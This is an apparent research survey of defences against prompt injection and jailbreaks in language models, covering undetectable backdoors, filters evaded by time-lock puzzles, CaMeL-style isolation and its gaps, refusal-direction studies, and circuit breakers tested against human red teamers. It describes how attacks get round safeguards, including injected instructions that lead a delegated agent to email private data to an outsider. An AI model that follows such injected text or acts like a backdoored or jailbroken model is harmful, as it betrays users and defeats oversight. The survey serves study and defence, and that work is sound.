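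Supporters of red teaming can reply that mechanistic explanation offers no guarantee either, as Nanda acknowledges. A failed search for attacks is also informative if the attacker was strong and the researchers report how extensive the search was. Nasr and colleagues ran a search program against models with no added defence. In the cases where it succeeded, it typically needed 13 attempts to find its first success against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 58 against GPT-5 Mini. Neither model was secure, but GPT-5 Mini took more effort to attack. OpenAI doubts that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection, any more than online scams, and aims to keep making attacks more difficult and costly.

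Developers also need to find only the flaws that attackers would find, as long as they find them first. They have advantages in this, including large amounts of computing power and access to the agent's reasoning. But they can't assume that attackers will search in the same places. Jain and colleagues found that three attacking models together discovered 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone, although the three also had three times as many contests. They add that an automated attacker may refuse to try things that a person would. A developer that relies on one automated attacker will therefore probably miss some attacks, however long that attacker runs.

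How much this matters depends on how much harm one missed attack could do. Peng and colleagues say rapid response works best when each failure does little damage, so the developer has time to notice and patch it. If a single answer could help someone cause a catastrophe, or if nobody notices the attack, the patch will come too late.

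## The case for limiting damage from attacks nobody foresaw

Red teaming and defence by explanation both depend on someone finding a weakness before it causes serious harm. Supporters of a third position assume that defenders will miss some weaknesses, so they try to limit what an attacker can gain from one. If a bookshop's AI assistant has no way to issue refunds, no customer email can trick it into issuing one. The shop doesn't have to predict the trick, recognise it or understand why it works.

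The limit also stops the assistant from issuing legitimate refunds. Whether the limit is worthwhile depends partly on how often prediction and detection fail. Supporters can cite mathematical proofs that detection must sometimes fail, but the proofs cover less than their titles suggest.

### Backdoors that no test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The model does well on every test the bank runs. But the company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering a few insignificant digits.

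The method uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company builds the checking step into the model, which behaves normally unless an input carries a valid signature. To find even one input on which the tampered model behaves differently from an untampered one, the bank would in effect have to forge a signature, which cryptographers assume is computationally infeasible.

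This works on any classifier, but only if the bank can't look inside it. In a second result, the bank can read every weight and all the training data and still can't tell whether the model has a backdoor. The company trains the model by the standard method and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two simple kinds of network, one of them with a single hidden layer, assuming that certain mathematical problems are as hard as they seem. Their proof doesn't extend to large language models.

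They conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted source has to accept the risk of a backdoor, and they call for ways to neutralise backdoors without detecting them. Further training isn't a reliable way to do this, because the signature backdoor can survive it. Adding random noise to each input can disrupt the altered digits, but the defender has to know roughly how large the alterations are, and an attacker who expects the noise can make them larger.

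Kaneko (2026) showed in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that attackers can't get this kind of secrecy by poisoning training data, which is how most backdoors in research on language models are made. The attacker adds training examples that pair the trigger with the behaviour they want. If training can teach the model the trigger rule from those examples, a defender with as many examples can run the same training and learn the rule too.

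Kaneko tested this on four language models with triggers hidden in lists of 16 numbers. When the trigger depended on the number in one secret position, the attacker's models recognised it with 86% to 94% accuracy and the defender's with 85% to 93%. When the trigger depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, both sets of models did no better than guessing.

However, the defender in these experiments had examples of the trigger. A developer who faces an unknown backdoor starts with none, and practical scanners may or may not be able to supply them. Kaneko's proof also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly. In 2024, Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic checks into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. The danger that Goldwasser and colleagues describe is therefore most serious for someone who gets a finished model from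 a supplier they can't trust.

### Filters with less time than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved a similar result about filters that screen prompts. They hide a harmful request in a time-lock puzzle, a message that nobody can read without doing a set amount of computation. The model has time to solve the puzzle, but a much faster filter doesn't, so it can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one. The proof requires the filter to be faster than the model, which Ball and colleagues consider realistic because a developer who had a trustworthy filter as powerful as the model could use it in place of the model.

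They also proved that filters on a model's answers can fail, even when the filter has more computing time than the model. The proof applies only when it is hard to judge whether an answer is harmful, as with a complicated business plan that quietly excludes certain customers.

These proofs show that some possible models would defeat every such filter, but they don't show that any model now in use would. Ball and colleagues admit that the model in their main proof may behave in a contrived way, but argue that contrived weaknesses have become real before. They cite a flaw in Ethereum contracts that seemed theoretical until someone used it in 2016 to steal over $60 million. Encoded jailbreaks already resemble the proof on a small scale, since a large model may be able to read a cipher that the small filter in front of it can't.

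The software developer Simon Willison (2025) argues in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that a filter isn't enough, even if it catches nearly all the attacks people actually use. He writes that in application security "99% is a failing grade", because attackers will look for the other 1%.

The proofs don't clearly favour limiting damage over explaining attacks. Ball and colleagues consider only filters outside the model, and they conclude that safety requires access to its internals, which interpretability researchers also want. But Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for some simple networks, full access isn't enough to find a backdoor.

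### The comparison with SQL injection

Supporters of limiting damage also have a precedent in attacks on website databases. Many early websites inserted whatever a visitor typed into commands written in SQL, the language programs use to instruct databases, so a visitor who typed a piece of SQL could make the database run it. According to David C of the National Cyber Security Centre, these attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare.

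Programmers fixed SQL injection with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a command containing a placeholder and supplies the visitor's text separately, so the database treats that text as data rather than as part of the command. This change stopped the whole class of attacks, including ones nobody had thought of, without anyone having to list the malicious inputs.

Willison named "prompt injection" after SQL injection because developers were repeating the mistake of mixing trusted and untrusted text. But David C considers the comparison dangerous because a language model, unlike a database, has no way to separate instructions from data. Developers can mark some text as data or train the model to give it less authority, but that only makes injections less likely to succeed.

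David C prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A program is a confused deputy when someone who lacks its permissions tricks it into using them on their behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C doubts that anyone can completely fix a language model, and advises developers to restrict its actions with conventional software. One simple rule is that when a model reads text from someone, its permissions should drop to that person's. Under this rule, an assistant that reads a stranger's email can't do anything the stranger couldn't. If the remaining risk is too high, a language model may be unsuitable for the task.

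Rando and colleagues see little hope of principled defences for language models, partly because nobody can formally define a harmful answer. Restricting actions also avoids part of this problem, because a forbidden action, such as sending a company's files to an address outside the company, is much easier to define.

### How CaMeL works

In 2025, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published CaMeL, a system that separates commands from data outside the model. Willison explains it with a user who asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. Bob's address and the name of the document are in the meeting notes, which an attacker may have altered. CaMeL handles the request as follows:

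1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request but not the notes. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, with steps to find the notes, extract the address and the document's name, fetch the document and send it.
2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program and calls the tools. It stores the notes in a variable whose contents the privileged model never sees.
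3. When the program needs a fact from the notes, a "quarantined" model reads them and returns the answer. This model can't use any tools.
4. The interpreter tags each value with where it came from and who may read it, and anything derived from that value inherits the tags. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy. It then makes the call, blocks it or asks the user.

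Suppose the attacker adds a line to the notes telling the assistant to delete the user's files. The quarantined model may be fooled, but it can't delete anything, and the program has no step that deletes files. Willison proposed this division between two models in 2023. Debenedetti and colleagues noticed that the attacker could still replace Bob's address with their own, and the program would run as planned but send them the document. The tags close this gap by showing that the address came from the notes, so the interpreter can stop and ask the user before sending anything.

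*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the central guarantee, control-flow integrity, which means that untrusted text may affect which branch of the program runs but can't add a step that the program didn't already contain. This holds however the attacker words the injection, which is why Nasr and colleagues left such defences out of their tests.

CaMeL's guarantee holds only if the user's request and the output of some tools can be trusted, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*. CaMeL therefore doesn't protect against jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker and the harm is usually in the answer itself.

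### The cost in completed tasks

CaMeL stops many attacks, but it also prevents agents from completing many harmless tasks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran it on banking tasks from AgentDojo, a standard test of agents that read text containing prompt injections. With its security policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but it completed only 18 of 48 attempts at harmless tasks, about half as many as with the policies off. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks in AgentDojo but completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. The paper's own system completed 59, but a small share of attacks succeeded against it.

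CaMeL completes fewer tasks partly because the model has to write the whole program in advance, without seeing the data it will handle. Peters-Gill and colleagues isolated this effect by switching the policies off. CaMeL then lowered the success rate on a test of multi-step professional tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. This loss will probably keep shrinking as models get better at planning.

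The policies also block some legitimate tasks, and better models may not reduce this problem. For example, a user who asks an agent to pay the bill in a file wants it to act on untrusted text, which a strict policy forbids. Garby and colleagues report the same pattern in TypeGuard, another recent system, which completed 15 of 21 workplace-chat tasks without policies and 8 with them. CaMeL completed 7 of the same tasks.

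CaMeL also uses more computation. According to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), it needed about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median task. Somebody also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. Willison worries that users who constantly have to approve actions will start approving everything.

Some researchers deliberately make their agents less useful to limit the damage from attacks. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) discusses a paper in which 11 researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere prevent their agents from "solving arbitrary tasks". This restriction is reasonable for an assistant that only books meetings, but it is a poor fit for the general-purpose agents that companies most want to sell.

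### Successors and the attacks that remain

CaMeL's successors in 2026 extend it to new settings, and several of them began with an attack that the original design can't stop.

Peters-Gill and colleagues studied agents that delegate work to other agents. They gave three agents CaMeL's protection and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. An injection in the database couldn't change the first two agents' programs. But the agent in charge put the summary into its instructions to the third agent, which treated them as coming from its user. The third agent added a step and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider, even though each agent had followed its own rules.

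Their repair, multi-CaMeL, resembles a parameterised query in that agents send each other instructions and untrusted values through separate channels. In tests on five models, injections succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. These attacks came from a fixed collection, and none succeeded against GPT-5.5 even with no added defence, so the explanation of why the repair works is stronger evidence than the zero success rate.

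Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to protect. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write a plan covering everything the agent might find on the screen. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four for AgentDojo tasks. The protected agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading unprotected agents.

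An attacker still can't add a step to such a plan, but can trick the agent into taking the wrong branch, for example by disguising an advertisement as a cookie notice that the plan tells the agent to click. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering, and expect any defence against it to work only some of the time. CaMeL's policies help little here, because a policy can forbid sending an email to a stranger, but no one can tell what a click will do without knowing what is under the cursor.

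CaMeL's own software has gaps too. Garby and colleagues found that its interpreter can miss a leak when a program leaves a variable unchanged, since the lack of change can reveal a secret. They therefore designed a programming language for agents and used a proof checker to verify that it tracks information correctly. Their agent, Randori, completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL without its policies, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. It managed this partly because its programs can explicitly mark an untrusted value as trusted when a task requires it.

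Both successful attacks involved the same task. The user asked the agent to pay the bill in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Tracking where information came from can't solve this, because the real bill and the false one come from the same file. The CaMeL paper describes the same case and treats it as outside the system's scope.

The language also offers some protection against the backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues warned about. Even if an attacker fully controls the model that writes the program, the program can do only what the checks on its tools allow. This no longer holds if the program can mark values as trusted without restriction, so the developer has to limit when it can do so.

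CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the program before it runs. For example, a company might require approval before its security agent disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeLoT examines the possible paths through the program, and if one lacks the approval step, it shows that path to the model so the model can fix the program. The check may reject some safe programs because it simplifies loops.

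The evidence for all these systems comes from benchmarks, so it can't settle how much work they would prevent in an ordinary office.

### A rival to explanation, or a use of it?

CaMeL's design assumes that prompt injection works because models don't reliably separate instructions from data. If they did, there would be little reason to keep the privileged model away from the notes. Later work on role confusion added detail to this explanation, including evidence that models judge who wrote a text partly by its style, as Willison (2026) recounts in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*.

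Willison proposed the two-model design three years before the work on role confusion appeared. He needed to know only that models obey injected text, not why. If the role confusion theory turned out to be wrong, CaMeL would work just as well. Against prompt injection, one broad fact about models was therefore enough to design a defence that blocks many attacks nobody has yet written, without a detailed account of the model's internals.

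Researchers used detailed explanations of CaMeL itself to find the attacks that remain. Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, CaMeL's guarantee fails in any system where agents protected only by CaMeL call one another and one of them reads untrusted data. They derived this specific claim about a kind of attack from how the system works, although they also built the attack that confirmed it. They could be this specific because people wrote the interpreter's rules and can read them, whereas nobody has a comparable description of the language models that CaMeL contains.

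## Do different jailbreaks work through the same internal mechanism?

Limiting what an agent can do does little to stop jailbreaks, so developers mostly have to choose between explaining how they work and searching for more of them. The case for explaining them depends partly on whether very different jailbreaks disable the same part of a model. If they do, protecting that part should stop new ones too. If each kind works in its own way, developers will learn little about the next kind by understanding the last, and they may as well keep searching.

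Researchers have published good evidence for both views. They were often measuring different things, and sometimes they used the same name for them.

### The refusal direction

The idea of a shared mechanism owes a lot to Andy Arditi and colleagues, who published *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* in 2024. They computed r from 128 harmful instructions, h₁ to hₙ, and 128 harmless ones, s₁ to sₙ:

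r = (1/n) Σ x(hᵢ) − (1/n) Σ x(sᵢ)

where n = 128 and x(p) is the activation at one layer and one token when the model reads instruction p. They did this at every layer, for each of the tokens that the chat format adds after the user's text. From this large set of candidates, they kept the r that best switched refusal off when they erased it and on when they added it, while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible.

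The method worked on all 13 open models tested, which had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Adding r made one model refuse a question about the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

Arditi and colleagues had picked r because it controlled refusal, but they said they didn't know what it meant. It might stand for refusal, or for something like "harm" or "danger". Erasing r also didn't always stop a model from refusing. After they removed it permanently from Llama 2 70B, the model gave harmful answers to 63% of test requests without a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), but to only 4% with its default system prompt, which included safety guidelines. If r had been the model's only means of refusing, those guidelines should have made little difference, so the model probably had another way to refuse.

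Later work has found several different directions for refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. The directions for unsafe requests were closer to one another than to those for requests that were too vague or beyond the model's abilities. Yet adding any of the directions had much the same effect, and the model refused both harmful and harmless requests more often. According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can each control refusal.

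Arditi and colleagues also studied how one jailbreak affects a model's internal activity. They added a gibberish suffix that worked well on a small Qwen model to 128 harmful instructions, and compared it with random suffixes of the same length. r stayed strong with the random suffixes, but the jailbreak suffix reduced it to about the level of a harmless request. They then examined the eight attention heads that contributed most to r. These heads normally attend to the harmful instruction, but with the jailbreak suffix they attended to the suffix instead.

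This is a fairly detailed explanation, but of a single suffix in a single model.

### Evidence for a common mechanism

Yu and colleagues claim that varied attacks all suppress r, based on two experiments with Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, using four kinds of attack. For each successful jailbreak, they measured how far and in what direction the attack moved the model's activations from those for the plain request. All four kinds moved the activations in a direction roughly opposite to r, and the match was much closer than chance would produce. They then reran the successful attacks while holding the activations along r at their usual level for harmful requests. Most of the attacks stopped working, and the models still wrote as well as before.

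Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, tried a wider range of attacks, using 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful prompts. For each type that worked on a given model, they averaged the difference in activations between requests with the jailbreak and the same requests without it to get a "jailbreak vector". If two types work in unrelated ways, subtracting one type's vector from the model's activations should do little to stop the other.

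The team reran attacks that had already succeeded on four easily jailbroken models, this time with a vector subtracted, and nearly all of them failed. The table shows the share that still succeeded, averaged over the different vectors.

| Model | Jailbreak vector | Jailbreak vector without its harmfulness component | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2% | 48% | 66% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2% | 40% | 57% |
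| Qwen1.5 14B | under 1% | 30% | 61% |
| MPT 7B | 5% | 7% | 71% |

Even the vector from gibberish suffixes stopped attacks written in ordinary English. The random vectors are an important control because they stopped about a third of the attacks just by disturbing the model.

The third column shows a test of one idea about what the vectors have in common. Most of the models seemed to represent a request as less harmful when it came with a jailbreak, so the team removed the harmfulness direction from each vector and tested the vectors again. On three of the models they then stopped far fewer attacks, which suggests that much of their shared effect came from that direction. On MPT the removal made little difference, so the effect there must have come from something else. The size of the drop in represented harmfulness also didn't reliably predict whether an attack would succeed. One role-playing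 attack worked on Qwen about 96% of the time, even though it lowered represented harmfulness relatively little.

There are two reasons to be cautious about these results. First, subtracting the vectors also harmed ordinary answers. Qwen, the model on which the vectors worked best, lost 16 percentage points on a general-knowledge test, although the team had not tuned the strength of the intervention. Second, the collection left out attacks written in two common encodings and attacks spread over several messages. Encoded attacks are among the most likely to work through a different mechanism.

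*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, presented at ICLR 2026, gives some support to that suspicion. Across 20 open models and 33 attacks, jailbreaks transferred more often between models that represented harmless prompts in similar ways. To test whether the similarity was the cause, the researchers made models more alike by training one to imitate another on harmless prompts only, and transfer increased. Attacks that ask the model to play a character transferred far more often than attacks that use ciphers.

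The paper's explanation is that natural-language attacks exploit what models have in common, while ciphers exploit the quirks of a particular model. Because the study compares models, it can't show that two attacks use the same mechanism within a single model. But it makes a shared mechanism more plausible for the natural-language attacks that make up most of Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery's collection than for the encodings they left out.

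### Training a model to refuse without the usual signal

Yu and colleagues used this explanation to design ReFAT, a training method that teaches a model to refuse without relying on r. In their final version, they recomputed r only every four training steps, and they dropped the correction term m because it slowed training and barely improved the results.

The table shows attack success rates before and after ReFAT.

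| Attack | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish suffix (GCG) | 27.1% → 13.3% | 63.5% → 16.6% | 61.4% → 11.6% |
| Rewriting by a second model (PAIR) | 29.9% → 11.5% | 69.7% → 21.8% | 38.4% → 8.8% |
| Wording evolved by software (AutoDAN) | 2.1% → 0.9% | 77.4% → 28.5% | 13.0% → 6.5% |
| Scripts written by people | 7.1% → 5.5% | 72.9% → 6.5% | 26.2% → 9.9% |
| Erasing r inside the model | 53.3% → 10.4% | 85.6% → 21.1% | 92.8% → 18.8% |

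Every attack's success rate fell, but part of the drop came from ordinary refusal training. When the team trained Gemma on the same data without erasing r, human-written scripts also succeeded 9.9% of the time. But ordinary training did little against gibberish suffixes on any of the three models, while ReFAT reduced their success substantially.

Latent adversarial training, a rival defence to ReFAT, makes no assumption about r. It searches for the change to the activations that would do the most damage and trains the model to withstand it. On Llama 3 8B, it did better than ReFAT against gibberish suffixes (9.1% of attacks succeeded) and worse against rewriting (20.7%). ReFAT was clearly ahead only when the attacker erased r directly, which is what ReFAT had trained the model to withstand.

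The training results are weaker evidence for a common mechanism than they first appear, because a method that ignores the proposed mechanism gives similar protection against ordinary attacks. The clear benefit of the explanation was efficiency, since ReFAT, which is based on it, needed about a tenth of the computation.

### Evidence that jailbreaks differ

Kirch and colleagues tested whether jailbreaks share universal features and concluded that they don't. Their main evidence is that their probes were bad at predicting whether attack methods left out of training would succeed. The probes read the last token of each prompt, before the model responded. On four of the five models, average accuracy on the left-out methods was only 41% to 64%, depending on the model and the type of probe, compared with at least 70% on methods included in training. On the fifth, Ministral 8B, accuracy on the left-out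 methods was 74% to 79%.

Accuracy below 50% is surprising because it is worse than a coin toss. A feature that accompanied success in the training attacks may have accompanied failure in the new one. A more mundane explanation is that the probe's cut-off between success and failure was badly placed for the new method, since attack methods differ enormously in how often they work (on Ministral, the median method succeeded 26% of the time and the best more than 90%). In that case, the probe could still have generally scored successful attempts higher than failed ones. A measure of ranking such as AUC would help to distinguish these explanations.

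The results for Ministral are hard to explain if the feature that jailbreaks share is a loss of refusal. Ministral had no safety training, so it had less refusal to lose, yet its probes performed best on new jailbreak methods. This may be entirely because there were also more successful jailbreaks of Ministral to train the probes on.

The team's steering experiments support the same conclusion. Shifting activations according to a non-linear probe, which can learn curved boundaries, cut compliance with plain harmful requests from 21% to about 5% on average. Shifting them according to a linear probe, which uses a single direction as r does, cut compliance only to 15%. Kirch and colleagues infer that jailbreaks depend on features too complicated for one direction to capture, but they concede that there may be universal features their probes couldn't find.

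*JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) argues for a general pattern, but its measurements also show large differences. The study examined seven attacks on five Llama and Vicuna models and measured how strongly each component pushed the model towards starting its reply with a word like "Sorry" or "Sure". In Llama 2 7B, one attention head stood out for refusal and another for agreement. In the table, 1 means the refusal head is as active as on a plain harmful request, or the agreement head is as active as on a harmless one.

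| Input to Llama 2 7B | Refusal head | Agreement head |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| Harmless request | −0.08 | 1.00 |
| GCG | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| PAIR | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| DeepInception | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| ReNeLLM | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| CodeChameleon | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| GPTFuzz | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| AutoDAN | 0.76 | 0.02 |

The team concludes that all the attacks weaken refusal and strengthen agreement, by different amounts. This holds as a general trend, since the further an attack shifted the two heads, the more harmless a probe tended to rate the prompt (correlations of 0.64 to 0.79 across the five models). But in Llama 2 7B, GCG and PAIR left the refusal head fully active, GPTFuzz suppressed it but barely affected agreement, and AutoDAN changed neither very much. In one AutoDAN example, the model began by refusing, but the refusal signal faded as it wrote, and it then answered.

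The same attack can also act differently on two closely related models. CodeChameleon halved the refusal head's activity in Llama 2 7B but did not reduce it in Vicuna 7B, a Llama model with further training. An explanation of how an attack works on one model therefore may not apply to others.

Newer models differ from one another as well. *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) compared the likely openings of a model's reply to a plain request with the opening it produced under attack. In Gemma 4, 76% of the high-risk openings produced under attack were not among the likely openings measured for the plain request. In Qwen 3.8, 57% were already among them but were high-risk only in the context of the attack. The paper describes these as patterns in the output and makes no claim about what caused them inside the models.

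### Recognising harm without refusing

Some of the conflict may come from treating a model's signal for harmfulness and its signal for refusal as one. The two normally occur together, so subtracting the model's activations on harmless requests from its activations on harmful ones could isolate either signal.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao et al., 2025) found that activations at the last token of the user's text cluster by whether the prompt is harmful. Activations at the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that the chat format adds, cluster by whether the model will refuse. The team therefore took a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second.

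To check that the two directions had different effects, Zhao and colleagues asked the model whether a harmless request could cause harm, and told it to reply "No" or "Certainly". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that "No" isn't really a refusal to answer. They replied that the refusal direction may be fairly shallow and mainly makes the model produce words of refusal. In that case, "No" is weak evidence about the model's judgement, but the experiment still shows that the two directions affect the model differently.

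They also found jailbreaks that reduced the refusal signal and left much of the harmfulness signal in place. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, compared three attacks on Llama 3.1 8B and found three different combinations:

- A role-playing attack left harmfulness high but suppressed refusal.
- PAIR, in which a second model rewrites the request, suppressed harmfulness but left refusal active.
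- An attack that hides the request in computer code suppressed both.

In the role-playing and PAIR attacks, both signals became strong again once the model started writing its harmful answer. In the code attack, they recovered less. Chua and colleagues think the signals return too late, after the model has already committed to answering. Their defence trains the model to link the two signals.

Zhao and colleagues' result for PAIR seems to contradict that of Yu and colleagues, who found that PAIR suppresses refusal, but the two teams may have measured the same signal and given it different names. Yu and colleagues measured their "refusal feature" at the last token of the user's turn, which may be close to where Zhao and colleagues found harmfulness. If so, both teams saw PAIR make a harmful request look harmless.

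Models that accept images also appear to recognize harm in some requests that they answer anyway. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, note that adding even a blank image to harmful text raised the jailbreak success rate on one such model by 28%. In the three models they examined, activations for successful jailbreaks were easy to distinguish from those for harmless requests, and the harmful answers often came with safety warnings.

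The same team computed a direction from the average refused request to the average successful jailbreak. They derived it from one dataset, but in other datasets, too, successful attacks moved activations further along it than failed ones did. This suggests that image jailbreaks have a common effect. However, they defined the direction by whether attacks had succeeded, so some relation to success in other datasets would be expected.

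### A shared effect with different causes

A shop's burglar alarm may stay silent because a thief cut its power cable or covered its sensor. A guard who sets off the alarm by hand will scare away either thief, but a guard who has learned to look only for cut cables won't notice a covered sensor.

A similar explanation would reconcile most of these experiments. Different jailbreaks may have different causes early in the model's computation but all lead to a loss of refusal later on. Yu and colleagues, and Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, pushed activations back towards refusal, which could stop an attack whatever its cause. Kirch and colleagues used probes to predict which attempts would succeed, and the probes may have learned signs of particular causes that were missing from new attacks.

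The HARC comparison supports this reading most directly. The role-playing and code attacks both suppressed refusal, but only the code attack also hid the harm. The 11 refusal directions are also consistent with this reading, since they differ in geometry but have similar effects. The steering experiments are less helpful because their results would have been the same if jailbreaks shared one mechanism from beginning to end.

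Other results suggest that some jailbreaks work without suppressing refusal. In HARC, PAIR succeeded while the refusal signal was still active. The refusal head in Llama 2 7B was as active under GCG and PAIR as on a plain harmful request, although the signal may have weakened in other heads. When a reply begins with a refusal and then complies, the model was clearly still refusing when it started writing. In these cases, a stronger push to answer may have outweighed an intact refusal, which would be closer to the competing objectives that Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed in 2023.

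The held-out results of Kirch and colleagues are also a problem for the idea that jailbreaks share a mechanism. If successful jailbreaks had all suppressed refusal by the end of the prompt, a probe reading the last token should have been able to learn this and apply it to new methods. The probes may have relied on easier clues, as detectors often do, or some models may lose refusal only while writing the reply. But a theory that allows the shared effect to occur at any point is much harder to test.

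The evidence therefore supports a shared late effect for many plain-language jailbreaks on small open models, but not for jailbreaks in general. A better test would trace what weakens refusal in a varied set of attacks, then restore the refusal signal in those same attacks and see which ones fail. This would combine the restoration done by Yu and colleagues with the tracing of components done by He and colleagues, since neither study did both.

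Even a reliable shared effect would be more useful for blocking attacks than for forecasting them. A developer would know which signal to protect, but not which inputs can suppress it. For example, some of the gibberish suffixes that got past ReFAT led Llama to answer in Italian or very colloquial English, whereas Yu and colleagues had computed r from ordinary instructions. They discovered this gap by attacking the finished model. The theory of mismatched generalization, which involves no internal measurements, would have given them a reason to check other languages first.

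## Do defences built on internal mechanisms stop unseen and adaptive attacks?

If many jailbreaks disturb the same internal signal, a developer can try to protect that signal without knowing what the next jailbreak will look like. Researchers have built several defences this way and reported low attack success rates for most of them. How meaningful those rates are depends on which of two tests the researchers used.

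One kind of test uses unseen attacks, which were neither used to build the defence nor designed to beat it. The other uses an adaptive attacker. Suppose the bookshop trains its assistant to resist customers who ask it to play a butler. A customer who asks for the murderer's name in Zulu is using an unseen attack. If the assistant refuses, and the customer works out why and returns with a better trick, the customer is an adaptive attacker. An assistant that resists the request in Zulu may still give in to someone who keeps trying.

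### Interrupting the harmful answer

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, proposed interrupting a model while it writes a harmful answer. They argued that the internal states behind such an answer don't depend on the attack that prompted it, so a developer would need examples of harmful answers but not of attacks. Circuit breakers work with patterns across many neurons, an approach that co-author Dan Hendrycks favours.

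The method retrains a copy of the model on two sets of text, one harmful and one harmless. Training minimises

L = c₁ · max(0, cos(a, a′)) + c₂ · ‖b − b′‖

where a and a′ are the activations of the original model and the copy on a harmful text, and b and b′ are their activations on a harmless one. The cosine is 1 when two sets of activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The first term therefore pushes the copy's activations on harmful text away from those that would have continued the answer, and the second keeps everything else as it was. As training goes on, c₁ falls and c₂ rises. For models that already refuse well, such as Llama 3, the team often left out the harmful request and kept only the answer, so that the copy would learn to break off even after its refusal had failed.

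Circuit breakers reduced the average success rate across plain requests and nine kinds of attack from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama 3 8B and from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral 7B. A Mistral model trained specifically against gibberish suffixes did slightly better against them (7.8% of attacks succeeded, compared with 11.2% for circuit breakers). But it did much worse when a second model rewrote the request (59.9%, compared with 23.3%).

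The model never trained on these attacks, but Zou and colleagues chose the method's settings using attacks from the same benchmark, so the attacks weren't entirely new to the researchers.

### Half an hour with a person

Within weeks, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) reported in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* a 100% success rate with an attack that needs full access to the model, compared with 10% to 16% in the original paper. They point out that outsiders don't have this access to closed models, and that the attack also worked on three models without circuit breakers.

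Li, Han and colleagues ran a more realistic test in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*. They hired experienced red teamers who could use only a chat window, and gave each up to 30 minutes to get an answer to a harmful request. Up to three people tried each of 240 requests. The table compares their success with that of six automated attacks, counting a request as answered if any of the six worked.

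| Defence, on Llama 3 8B | Six automated attacks combined | People, over several messages |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| Latent adversarial training | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DeRTa, which trains on the model's written answers | 68.3% | 87.9% |

Human attackers also succeeded 70.4% of the time against Cygnet, a closed model that combines circuit breakers with related methods. Zou and colleagues had reported that every attack on Cygnet failed except one that needed full access. People found Cygnet easier to break than ordinary circuit breakers, although it had looked safer in automated tests.

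Li and colleagues warn against comparing the two columns too directly, because the human attackers had several messages and sometimes several attempts. The attackers also used long conversations, a kind of attack missing from the original evaluation, and could read each reply and adjust. The result therefore can't show whether circuit breakers failed because the attacks were new or because the attackers adapted. Li and colleagues published 537 successful conversations, and replaying them unchanged against a newer defence would help to separate these two explanations.

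The claim that circuit breakers work regardless of the attack looks much too strong. People got harmful answers to half of the requests in an average of 14 minutes, which wouldn't have happened if every harmful answer passed through the states that training had disrupted. The training texts probably covered only some of the ways a model can write something harmful. Nasr and colleagues later tailored an attack to the defence and succeeded every time.

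Circuit breakers still did better against human attackers than the other two open defences, latent adversarial training and DeRTa. This is some evidence for defences that work on a model's internals, though latent adversarial training also works on them and did only slightly better than DeRTa.

### Defences that never see a jailbreak

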